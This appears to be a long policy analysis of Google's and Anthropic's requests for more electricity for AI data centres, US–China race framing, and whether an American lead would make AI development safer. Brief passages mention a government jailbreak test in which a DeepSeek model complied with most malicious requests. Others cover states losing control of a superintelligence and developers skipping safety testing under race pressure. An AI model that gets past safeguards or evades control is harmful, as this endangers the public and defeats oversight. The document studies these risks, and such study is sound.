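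On the next page, Google writes that export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips abroad, work best alongside an energy and infrastructure buildout at home, "to maintain a durable competitive advantage". It doesn't say over whom, though Washington has aimed its chip controls mainly at China. The filing names China only in a passage on patents, where Google notes that China's new US patents rose by more than 30% in a year and warns that foreign owners could use wrongly granted patents to obstruct American AI companies.

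Just before its energy request, Google also writes that AI policymaking has "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" and often ignored how misguided regulation harms innovation and competitiveness. It credits the new administration with starting to change this, and lists energy first among four areas where action would sustain "this momentum". The case for the buildout is therefore part of an argument for giving risk less weight in policy, which Google made a few weeks before its own researchers warned of a race to the bottom on safety. Google still supports some safety work in the filing, asking the government to develop its own ability to test the most capable models for national security risks and to agree on risk thresholds with "aligned countries".

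### Porat at Stanford and in Pittsburgh

Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Google and its parent company Alphabet, made five of the ten statements. She made the first at a Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) summit in March 2025. According to SIEPR's *Google’s ‘radical rethink’* (2025), Porat said the United States had underinvested in its grid for two decades and now had to use existing capacity better and add new sources of energy.

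Porat also raised China when discussing the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days to limit exports of advanced chips. The limits covered friendly countries such as Switzerland and Israel, and she called the rule "befuddling". She argued that countries cut off from American technology would find an alternative, and that the rule, combined with China's rapid progress, could end America's lead. "Leadership can never be taken for granted," she said about the competition with China. The institute's account doesn't connect these remarks to the grid.

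Two months later Porat was one of four executives who signed the energy paper with the fifteen proposals. The words "China" and "race" do not appear in it, and the only competition Google discusses there is in the electricity markets of the West. The company promises "a new era of American leadership" and writes that leading in AI requires a significant increase in the country's electricity supply. It also lists national and global security among the benefits of AI, after growth, jobs, science, health and education. Google's case for the proposals is mostly economic and includes the claim that using more energy causes growth.

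In July 2025, Porat appeared with President Trump at an energy summit in Pittsburgh and announced that Google would invest more than $25 billion over two years in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. Google would also pay $3 billion under a 20-year agreement to modernize two hydropower plants in Pennsylvania. In the published text of her remarks, *Expanding energy capacity, innovation and opportunity in the AI-driven economy*, Porat (2025) thanked the president for pressing the nation to invest in AI and energy "so that America can continue to lead". Her two reasons for getting more out of the existing grid were lower costs for households and "faster deployment of AI". She treated speed as desirable in itself and did not mention a rival.

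### Davos, Congress and Houston

Porat named China again at an event in Davos, Switzerland, in January 2026. The power vacuum in the title of Goswami (2026), *China could fill AI power vacuum, Google's Porat warns*, is one of influence, not electricity. Porat said heads of state had told her that they would like to work with the United States on digital technology but would work with China if the United States was absent. Goswami compares this prospect to the Belt and Road Initiative, through which China paid for roads, ports and other projects in countries where American money was missing.

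Porat made a similar argument at Stanford. Both times she described a contest for foreign customers, which is a more direct argument for looser export rules and faster sales abroad than for a new power line in Ohio.

Google's clearest race language about electricity comes from the House hearing of February 24, 2026, where Marsden Hanna, the company's energy policy chief, told members, "Winning the AI race requires winning the energy race." He named no opponent in that sentence. Citizen Portal quotes it, reports no mention of China by Hanna, and paraphrases the rest of his argument as a matter of American competitiveness. New Kerala's *US AI Ambitions Stalled by Grid Delays* also quotes it but attributes the warning about China's faster construction to "experts". These news accounts are too brief to settle whether Hanna named China elsewhere in his spoken or written testimony.

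Others at the hearing did name China. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the full committee, told the panel that China understands the need for power and matches its use of AI with massive investment in data centers and energy (Babin, *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Powering America's AI Future*). With that on the record, Hanna's listeners could easily tell that the race he described was against China. According to Citizen Portal, he also assured them that Google's contracts cover the new infrastructure its sites need.

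A month later Porat spoke at CERAWeek, the energy industry's annual conference in Houston. Kearney (2026), in *US needs more energy development to power AI, Google president says*, quotes her as saying, "We are concerned that we are not full throttle on energy." The report is only a few sentences long and mentions neither China nor American leadership. In it, she expresses urgency but gives no reason beyond AI's need for power, though she may well have said more on stage.

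### The "global race" and the safety regulator

Google again does not mention China in its June 2026 paper on AI governance. The energy section does not mention leadership either. Google bases its case there on household bills and on everyday services that depend on data centers, such as online banking, hospitals and 911 systems. Leadership comes up in the introduction, where Google hopes to ensure that the United States "leads the world in the responsible and secure development" of AI, and at the start of the chapter on frontier models, the most capable ones.

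The word "race" appears once, in that chapter, where Google describes the board of the FARO, its proposed standards body. The board's independent directors and industry representatives would weigh safety and security against innovation and "speed to market in a global race".

This sentence comes closer to Google DeepMind's warning than anything in the company's writing on electricity, because Google wants the safety body's board to treat the pressure to move fast as a legitimate consideration. The rest of the proposal would reduce that pressure, since companies that obey the same rules have less to gain by cutting corners against one another. Before releasing a major new model, each developer would have to attest that it had followed its published safety framework and tested the model properly. Common standards would come later. But the rules would apply to models launched on the American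 market, so a foreign developer that didn't launch there would escape them unless its own government adopted similar rules.

### China's power lines

On June 17, 2026, Porat spoke with IBM chief executive Arvind Krishna at the Economic Club of New York. According to the summary in *Google CIO Ruth Porat on AI Optimism* (2026), a page on the interview site CEOInterviews.AI, she said that China had built 80 times more transmission capacity than the United States in the past ten years and presented this as a matter of national security. This is the only one of the ten statements in which a named Google executive reportedly compared the two countries' grids.

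The public part of the page gives the comparison in the site's own words, without quoting Porat, though the site says it checked its summary against a transcript. Hinchliffe (2026), who attended the lunch for Fortune, partly supports the summary in *Google's Ruth Porat takes a rosy view of AI's impact on communities*. She reports that Porat blamed any lack of capacity on years of underinvestment in American energy infrastructure, but she doesn't mention China. Porat probably did make the comparison, but it is unknown whether she also called it a race or said that America had to catch up.

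The 80-fold figure is also easy to misread. It compares the lines the two countries added in a decade, so it can be large simply because one country built very few. It doesn't measure the total size of either grid or how much China's advantage matters for AI.

China came up near the end of a nine-minute recording. Before that, Porat discussed the economic benefits of AI and the effect of data centers on electricity prices. She expected data centers' share of the country's electricity to rise to 12% and argued, much as Google did in its June paper, that they help restrain prices. She also said Google had freed a gigawatt of capacity by shifting work at its data centers on very hot or cold days. To Hinchliffe, Porat seemed to be defending data centers to a public worried about bills and jobs.

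### How strong the framing is

Only Golin and Porat, at the Economic Club, connected China directly to electricity, and both remarks are known only through other people's paraphrases. Including general talk of a race or American leadership, when used to argue for more electricity, raises the count to six of the ten by adding the Action Plan comments, the May 2025 paper, the Pittsburgh speech and Hanna's testimony.

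Porat's statements matter especially because, according to Hinchliffe, she leads decisions about Google's physical infrastructure for AI and often represents the company to governments. She named China at Stanford, in Davos and at the Economic Club, where much of the audience came from business. She spoke of American leadership instead when she appeared beside the president in Pittsburgh and in the policy paper she signed. Google's written requests to the federal government are also milder about China than Porat's talks to business audiences. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Hanna's written testimony could weaken the apparent one.

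Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive until 2011, made the full argument when he testified to a House committee in April 2025 on behalf of his think tank. Schmidt (2025) told members that China was investing "massively and strategically" to dominate both AI and energy, and concluded, "We are in a race, and we must win." None of the ten statements from Google combines China, electricity and a call to win. Hanna spoke of winning but, as far as the accounts show, did not mention China. The summary of Porat's talk covers China and the grid but includes no call to win. A critic who wants to hold Google itself responsible for race language about electricity would have to rely mainly on those two statements.

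## The case that an American lead makes AI safer

Some people who worry about the dangers of AI also want America to build data centers and power plants faster. They think the world is safer if the United States has a long lead over China in AI capability than if it has a short one. Their argument has five steps:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whether or not the United States does.
2. Whoever builds it first will do the most to shape the rules for using it.
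3. Building it takes enormous computing power, and therefore electricity.
4. A country well ahead of its rivals can afford to test its models and wait, but a country that is only just ahead cannot.
5. Slow permits and a weak grid hold American developers back, so removing these obstacles lengthens the lead and eases the pressure to cut corners.

Eric Schmidt and the AI company Anthropic have between them argued for most of this, but in separate places. Schmidt deals mainly with rules and power. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says its mission is to help humanity get through the arrival of very powerful AI safely. It argued in one paper for more electricity and in another that a lead helps safety.

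### Who writes the rules

China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. Schmidt told Congress in April 2025 that reaching that goal would let Beijing set global technical standards and norms. He called the American lead fragile, partly because Chinese companies had begun to innovate as well as imitate, and said China was "out-organizing us as a nation".

Schmidt also links AI closely to electricity because he expects AI systems to start learning from data they generate themselves, first in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer without a physical experiment. He thinks such systems would need only electricity to keep improving, though they would also need chips. A country short of power could then fall behind even if it had the best researchers.

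He also wants humans to keep control of lethal systems and wants talks with China about shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. But his reasons for saying America "must win" the race are security, prosperity and influence. He doesn't say that a lead would give developers more time for testing.

In *2028* (2026), Anthropic gives more specific reasons to care which country leads in AI. As of 2025, only three of China's thirteen top AI labs had published any safety test results. Anthropic also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, that used a common trick for getting around safeguards. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Chinese labs also often publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who has the weights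 can remove the safeguards.

Anthropic competes with these labs, and the figures describe companies that are behind and short of chips. The figures are reasonable evidence that safety practice differs between the two countries today, but weaker evidence of how Chinese labs would behave if they led.

### Anthropic's 50 gigawatts

Anthropic published its electricity requests in July 2025, two months after Google's. In *Build AI in America* (2025), it estimated that American AI would need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028. It expected a single leading training run to need a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. A handful of companies training at that level would together need 20 to 25 GW, and serving customers would need about the same amount or more.

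The forecast of a 5 GW site now looks too high, since the largest site on Epoch AI's list should reach less than half that in 2028. Developers could still spread one training run over several sites. Some had already done so, according to the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), a study of power and permitting from the last days of the Biden administration.

Many of Anthropic's requests match Google's, from quicker environmental reviews to more electricians. But while Google relies heavily on Congress, Anthropic argues that the president could do most of the work under existing law. Its options include:

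- leasing land owned by the Defense and Energy Departments to data center developers, which avoids state and local zoning;
- having the Energy Department join transmission projects as a partner, so that it can approve lines in place of state regulators;
- exempting projects vital to national security from parts of environmental review;
- as a last resort, using the Defense Production Act to make utilities connect a site.

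Anthropic wanted utilities to cut the wait for connecting new power plants from 4–6 years to 2–3 years. It also warned that a large training site would need its permits by 2026 to open in 2028, because construction alone could take two years.

Anthropic discusses China much more openly here than Google did in its own policy papers. It says China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, and typically issues construction permits within three to six months. Anthropic says many Chinese officials skirt environmental review, and it doesn't want America to copy that system, but it wants policymakers to remember how quickly a rival can build.

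It defends the buildout on grounds of national security, prosperity and innovation, and does not argue that more electricity would make AI safer. It also has a commercial interest in the buildout, since Amazon built the New Carlisle site for its use.

### What a lead would buy

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had linked an American lead to safety five months earlier, in an interview with Schneider (2025) for the podcast and newsletter *ChinaTalk*. If the United States and China are level at every stage, he said, both have strong economic and military reasons to keep going, and neither will stop without very strong evidence of danger. He accepted a common objection to AI safety laws, that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. But he said that with a two-year lead, American developers could perhaps spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead.

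Anthropic repeated the argument in 2026 and set a target of a 12-to-24-month American lead. It expects a close race to push companies to release models without prudent testing and to make governments reluctant to regulate.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that he preferred to widen America's lead by holding China back with export controls on chips rather than by building faster. He thought some acceleration was necessary but warned that more of it leaves less time to be careful. He also admitted that the whole approach "may be futile".

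To illustrate the difference between the two methods, suppose the United States will reach some dangerous level of capability in January 2030 and China will reach it a year later.

| Policy | United States arrives | China arrives | Lead | Date if the United States then waits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | January 2030 | January 2031 | 12 months | January 2031, level with China |
| Export controls delay China by a year | January 2030 | January 2032 | 24 months | January 2031, a year ahead |
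| More electricity speeds up the United States by a year | January 2029 | January 2031 | 24 months | January 2030, a year ahead |

Both policies double the lead. But if the country that built more power plants waits a year, it proceeds in January 2030, the same date as if it had changed nothing and not waited. Its extra year of lead only makes up for the time it lost by hurrying.

A supporter of the buildout can reply that some years are more useful for safety research than others. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. If he is right, a year spent studying a nearly dangerous system is more useful than a year spent waiting for one, and hurrying to that point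 could be sensible, but only if developers then actually stop.

The present lead is also much shorter than the one in Amodei's example. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind. If developers used a quarter of their lead for safety, as in Amodei's example, an eight-month lead would give them two months. In September 2026, Amodei said an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the whole lead Chan describes. Amodei therefore combines his proposal with tighter restrictions on chips and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

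### If the data centers go abroad

Anthropic's energy report opens with the question of whether America will "offshore" its AI infrastructure and let others lead. The safety concern is that American officials would find it harder to protect and supervise data centers in another country, particularly one with weak security or close ties to China.

Companies do have reasons to build data centers abroad. The White House reported in January 2025 that other countries were offering developers cheap power, permit exemptions and money, while American projects that connected to the grid in 2023 had typically waited five years. It cited forecasts that the data center markets in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would grow by 15 to 25% a year until 2030, which would double or triple their size in five years. Some of that growth would happen no matter how fast America built, because the Gulf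 states have their own customers and ambitions.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, modeled the costs of building data centers in different countries. Chips and servers make up most of the cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land or labor makes little difference and subsidies must be very large to matter. Delay costs more than losing the usual state tax incentives, which would cost a project about 60% as much as the delay in Carnegie's comparison. Slow approvals are therefore a plausible reason for companies to build abroad, and a more likely one than foreign subsidies.

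There is also evidence of weaker oversight abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. US export law does not stop this because it covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Faster permits in Virginia would not have stopped it either, because the companies were looking for chips they could not legally import. Anthropic proposes closing the loophole and does not mention electricity as part of the remedy.

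In 2025, Amodei was less worried about this kind of remote use. He pointed out that an American supplier can cut off a customer at once, while a country that has the chips can train one model after another. By that reasoning, who can switch off a data center matters more than where it is.

The evidence thus supports the claims that delay is costly and that some foreign sites fall outside American controls. It does not show that slow American permitting is sending the most sensitive work to those sites. All four huge sites in Epoch AI's estimates above are in the United States.

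Carnegie argues that no single democracy could build the world's AI infrastructure, and recommends that democracies pool their land, power and capital. On that view, data centers in allied democracies help, and the worry about location applies mainly to countries such as the Gulf monarchies.

### What would have to be true

A lead makes AI safer only if the developers who hold it use it to work on safety. More electricity helps every American developer, careful or not, and a company two years ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of a rival in California. Schmidt wants private companies to use America's advantages for "innovation and commercialization at speed", which would use the lead for something other than safety.

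Amodei replies that American companies all live under the same law, so Congress can slow them down together. He also believes that a careful company can start a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he concedes that this approach works best for the company in front and that being in front "also accelerates the field". He now proposes a law with outside audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. The safety benefit of a lead would then depend on a law that Congress has not yet passed.

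The argument also fails if rivals respond by speeding up. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical commentary on Amodei's essay, asks how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage. One reply is that China is already going as fast as it can. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies and has no interest in coexistence. If so, an American buildout would not make China speed up. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers cannot get enough chips to catch up, however alarmed Beijing may be. This second reply is less convincing for electricity, because Anthropic itself lists abundant, cheap energy among the strengths of Chinese labs.

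Beijing could also respond by refusing to cooperate. Anthropic instead expects safety talks to go best when America is far ahead. Evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, denounced Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Later that month, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

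Somebody must also decide when to stop and test. The fear that China will catch up, which motivates building a lead, is equally a reason never to use that lead to stop and test. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying that America was ahead and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Amodei wants to begin without the president. Anthropic has let outside evaluators in, and he wants the other companies to do the same before governments act. Alberto reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support.

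Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, disputes the fear that America would lose its lead by slowing down. In his view, America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which matters more than a few months' lead in research. Computing power increasingly does the work of researchers, so a country with that much of it could slow down without losing its position. Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and America could not. If he is right, America already has room to be careful, and the safety case for more electricity is less urgent, unless developers run out of power for the chips they have.

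## The case that the asks and the framing make racing worse

The safety case for an American lead works only if developers use the time they gain to be more careful. Critics of the buildout expect them to use it to go faster, and often conflate two arguments for this view. The material argument is that more power gives every competitor more compute, shortens the time between models, and ties up so much money that slowing down becomes expensive. The rhetorical argument is that once people call the buildout a national race, anyone who asks for restraint seems to be asking for defeat.

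Either argument could be right without the other. A company could lobby for power lines without mentioning a rival and still speed up all its competitors, and a speech about beating China could discourage caution even if nobody built the lines. The material argument applies more strongly to Google, since it has asked for a great deal of electricity and said fairly little about a race.

### More power for every competitor

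Almost all of Google's requests would help its rivals as much as Google, so they would do little for Google's lead. But they could shorten the time by which each developer leads the next.

Suppose a developer has half as much compute as the leader, and both multiply their compute by *g* each year. The developer reaches the leader's present level after ln 2 / ln *g* years. The table gives this time for that developer and for one closer to the leader.

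| Yearly growth in everyone's compute | Follower with half the leader's compute | Follower with two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| 3-fold | 8 months | 4 months |
| 4-fold | 6 months | 3.5 months |

These show that a buildout can reduce the months a leading company has for testing even if the ratio of compute between companies stays the same. They are not forecasts of anyone's lead, because compute is only one source of capability. Faster American permits may instead lengthen an American lead over other countries, because they speed up only American sites.

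More power also lets a developer train models more often. By the earlier arithmetic, a 1 GW site could repeat the training run for xAI's Grok 4 in about nine days, and a 2 GW site in under five. A developer might instead prefer one larger run or more experiments. If developers do train more often, the worry is that safety testing, which depends partly on people, will not speed up at the same rate.

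A 2026 Hoover Institution working paper describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among perhaps five companies and the other between the United States and China. If control is that weak, a shortage of electricity may be one of the few things slowing the competitors, and Google wants the government to end that shortage.

### Money that is hard to walk away from

Large investments can also make it harder to slow down. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, argued in 2025 that Microsoft, Google and Meta need AI to be profitable because they have funded so much of the boom. It warned that public support for data centers and their power supply would commit the public to paying for infrastructure for many years and entrench the largest firms. Seven technology companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, made up more than 30% of the S&P 500 share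 index, so a collapse in AI spending would hurt investors outside the industry. The institute concluded that AI firms were on their way to becoming "too big to fail".

In April 2026, Chan put the year's planned spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years.

Building a data center makes a later pause more expensive. In Epoch AI's model, a 1 GW site costs $8.5 billion a year, with only 7% of that going to electricity. A company that decides not to build saves the whole amount. If it builds the site and then shuts it for six months, it saves about $300 million on electricity and still bears about $4 billion in costs for idle chips and buildings.

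Google's promise to pay for power it orders but does not use makes a pause slightly more expensive still, because a company bound by such a promise could lose part of the $300 million saving.

This is a good argument that companies will resist shutting data centers down. It is a weaker argument that they will resist narrower restraint, such as stopping one risky training run, because they can switch the chips to serving customers or to safety research. The AI Now Institute is also worried mainly about concentrated corporate power and the cost to taxpayers, and a company can be too big to fail without being careless about safety.

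### The reply from ordinary use

Defenders of the buildout can say that most of the new power will serve ordinary cloud computing and everyday AI use. Some evidence supports them. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* attributes the spending partly to links with the companies' existing cloud business and partly to more customer interest than providers can handle. Anthropic had reason to stress training when it asked for 50 GW, but it expected serving customers to need about as much power as training, or more.

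The reply weakens any claim that each new gigawatt goes straight into the race. But serving ordinary customers and developing new models are still linked, because customer revenue pays for the next model and many of the same chips can do both.

Google's appeal to ordinary use also fits badly with race language. The hospitals and online banks in its June 2026 paper would need electricity even if the US were not competing with China. The more Google relies on ordinary use to answer the material argument, the less reason its executives have to talk about winning a race, as Marsden Hanna did in Congress.

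### Restraint as defeat

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assessed the dangers of race talk as well as those of an actual race, including developers cutting corners on safety and governance, and a higher risk of conflict. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on that paper to describe how this might happen. In its account, people who see AI research as a fierce competition start to treat precautions as "impediments" and to think in terms of victory and defeat, whether the race is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

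Delay costs money in any industry, but in a national race it also seems to help an enemy, so anyone who proposes a delay must defend their loyalty as well as their reasoning. The AI Now Institute's chapter on the AI arms race argues that the race framing protects companies by making calls for accountability look harmful to the national interest.

Some people argue that opposing data centers helps China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports one such reaction after Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI rules. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centers and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". An opinion article in the Washington Examiner is titled *America's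 AI doomers are doing Beijing's work*.

At a Senate hearing in May 2025, senators from both parties said they wanted to beat China, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes these statements as examples of race framing. Altman accepted regulation in principle, but his condition would exclude any rule that made developers wait and test. A lead is supposed to make AI safer by giving developers time to do that.

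In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a later article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that the race with China is largely a narrative. They write that American companies use the fear of losing to China to call for new energy infrastructure, among other things, while the race to AGI is really among those companies. They say China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority and want AI mainly for economic development. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize the country's computing power, as a serious state-led AGI project would require.

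Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" partly because believing it could make it true. If Beijing comes to believe that Washington is racing for permanent dominance, it has a reason to start racing too.

The obvious objection is that China may gain from American restraint whatever anyone calls the contest. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Americans would largely obey an agreement to slow down, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side did not. Transformer acknowledges that the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are pursuing AGI, though with far less money than their American rivals.

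But the argument against race rhetoric can hold even if the race is real. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is genuine but warns that a strategy based on an incomplete picture of it could do more damage than the threat itself. Race talk does harm if it leads people to treat every delay as a loss, even a short safety test that would barely set America back.

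### The race to superintelligence on its own terms

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept the main premises of people who want America to race to build artificial superintelligence, but argue that those premises are reasons not to race. Artificial superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human performance on almost every mental task. The premises are that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

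If so, a rival that saw America about to succeed would have good reason to attack its data centers or steal its models first. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this, and none helps. A rival might not understand the stakes, but then America would have no reason to race it. America might keep the project secret, but the data centers it needs are too big to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it still expected to win, but then it would be so close behind that America would have no time for safety.

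Anthropic's proposed lead of 12 to 24 months has a serious problem. A lead long enough for careful testing is also long enough to frighten China into interfering, at least if winning the race matters as much as the argument for racing assumes.

Katzke and Futerman add two other dangers. The first is that a state could lose control of its own system. Rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress, so only a sudden jump in capability would give one state a decisive advantage, and a sudden jump leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. The second is that a superintelligence able to defeat foreign armies would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their own country's institutions.

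They conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. The table gives their illustrative payoffs, where a higher number is better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Suppose America thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* to America, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect inspections could support an agreement.

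The result depends heavily on what a country gains by racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, holding back would be America's better choice only if it were more than 50% confident that China would hold back too. If it were above 10, the two countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing no matter how much it trusts the other. People who want America to race think a sole winner would gain a great deal. Katzke and Futerman think war, loss of control or the collapse of democracy would ruin those gains.

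In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question the value of winning, since it may not allow a country to dominate the losers. Together, the two papers make a race hard to defend, because if the prize is large enough to justify racing, a rival might fight to stop another country from winning it.

None of this applies directly to Google. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, and Google's talk of American leadership fits that description. But the distinction may be hard to maintain. They assume a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary AI development because it would need the very largest data centers. If dozens of companies run gigawatt sites for ordinary customers, inspectors will find it harder to identify one used for superintelligence.

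### Criticism of Google itself

Many critics of the race story focus on companies other than Google. Transformer's main example on data centers is OpenAI, which mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the White House's AI Action Plan and used the rivalry to support every proposal. Google barely mentioned China in its comments on the same plan. Transformer's article lists Alphabet as one of several companies that gave $1 million to President Trump's inauguration fund. The AI Now Institute does criticize Google by name, for helping to fund the boom and for dropping, in February 2025, its ban on using its AI in weapons.

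Jacobin's *Google's President Loves Trump's Anti-Climate Policies* reports that Ruth Porat, at a conference in Washington, called a speech by Interior Secretary Doug Burgum "fantastic" after he had promoted coal and other fossil fuels for data centers. She said that America had underinvested in power and needed to address the problem "to stay ahead". Jacobin's complaint is about the climate, but Porat was also clearly using competition to justify more electricity, though the quoted words do not name China.

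Environmental and community groups often criticize the race narrative and the data-center buildout together. Food & Water Watch's *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026) warns that the "myth" of a race gives technology companies free rein and will leave the country more polluted and less equal. Kneese and Woluchem (2025), in *Data Centers Aren’t the Future of American Prosperity*, object that the push for technological supremacy has brushed aside the effects on the climate and local economies. These harms could occur even if one careful company built every data center, so they are not evidence that the buildout makes developers race harder.

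### The argument from Google DeepMind's definition

Critics can argue on safety grounds that Google is aggravating a kind of danger that its own researchers identified. A race among developers roughly fits the definition of a structural risk in a paper by Shah and colleagues at Google's laboratory, and Google's requests, if they succeed, would give all the racers more electricity.

Google can reply that, by definition, no single company can remove a structural risk. If Google stopped lobbying, Anthropic and others would still ask for many of the same permits and power lines. This is a good answer to the claim that Google could end the race by itself.

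But the definition concerns who could have prevented a harm, and a company can add to a harm it could not have prevented. On a hot evening, one household can't prevent a blackout by turning off its air conditioner, but every air conditioner that is running adds to the load. Google's share of the pressure may be small, but the definition does not show that it is zero.

Critics also have a stronger answer, which is that Google cannot easily claim to be just one competitor among many while it asks for rules that would apply to all of them. Shah and colleagues say that the remedy for a structural risk is often a new norm or institution, and lobbying is one of the main ways a company influences those. If Google built its own data centers more slowly, its rivals could carry on as before, but if it persuaded Congress to change the law on permits, the change would affect them too.

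That answer makes Google responsible for what it asks of government, but it does not show that the requests do harm, which depends on whether developers with more power become less careful. Google can also point out that the FARO, its proposed standards body, is the kind of institution its researchers had in mind.

However, Google has not made its electricity requests conditional on the creation of the FARO. If Congress passed the permitting reforms but never created it, every developer would get the extra speed without the shared rules.

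## The case for building power with safety conditions attached

A government can increase the electricity available to data centers and still restrict what companies do with the AI models they train there. In one version of this policy, the government expands the power supply and regulates frontier models under a separate law. In another, it gives developers land, loans or faster permits only if they accept safety and security terms. The United States tried a limited form of the second version for about six months in 2025.

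### The order that Biden signed and Trump revoked

On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden issued *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites on their own land where private companies could build frontier AI data centers. Companies bidding for the sites would describe the training they planned and how they would protect it. Agencies would then try to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025. The offer was valuable because a full environmental impact statement took about four years on average, according to the White House.

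In return, the agencies were to write ten terms into the leases, as far as they judged this consistent with national security or the public interest. In July, President Trump revoked the order and issued his own, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The table compares the two orders.

| Subject | Biden, January 2025 | Trump, July 2025 |
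|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Leases for private developers | Kept |
| Permits | Priority for federal sites | Kept, with help for projects on private land too |
| Costs | Developer pays them all, including market rent | No such term; loans, grants and tax incentives possible |
| Power source | New clean power that matches the site's use hour by hour | No such term; gas and coal equipment qualifies for help |
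| Security | Federal standards for protecting buildings, equipment and model weights | No such term |
| Model testing | Agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to evaluate models for serious risks | No such term |
| Investors | Developer reports them and limits any the government distrusts | No such term |
| Government use | Access to models for national security work at market rates or better | No such term |
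| Small firms | Plan to sell them spare computing power | No such term |
| Chips | Some advanced chips made in America, or a plan to use them | No such term |

Trump kept the benefits and dropped the conditions. Agencies can still negotiate safety terms in individual leases, because his order does not forbid it, but they no longer have to. The rule that developers pay their own costs returned in March 2026 as the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, but the rules on security and testing did not return.

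Even Biden's terms would have done little to slow a dangerous project. Developers had to cooperate with the government's evaluations, but no lease term required them to delay or change a model that did badly in them. The leases also set targets of starting construction by January 2026 and running at full capacity by the end of 2027. A company that disliked the terms could build on private land.

The terms also had little time to bind anyone. Agencies were due to announce the winning bids by June 30, 2025, and Trump revoked the order 23 days later. The Defense Department's one-year deadline to write security rules with penalties had not yet arrived. Power lines last for decades, but a new president can quickly cancel an executive order, so anyone who wants to offer power in exchange for safety commitments needs terms that outlast one administration, such as a law or a signed contract.

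### Power in exchange for security

Between the two orders, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed a larger exchange. In "Special Compute Zones," federal agencies would help companies build AI clusters of at least 5 GW. The government would speed up permits, help finance new kinds of power plant, and use the Defense Production Act to prioritize orders for scarce equipment such as gas turbines. In return, the companies would secure their models against hackers working for foreign states. IFP (2025) also submitted the idea in response to a federal request for advice on AI.

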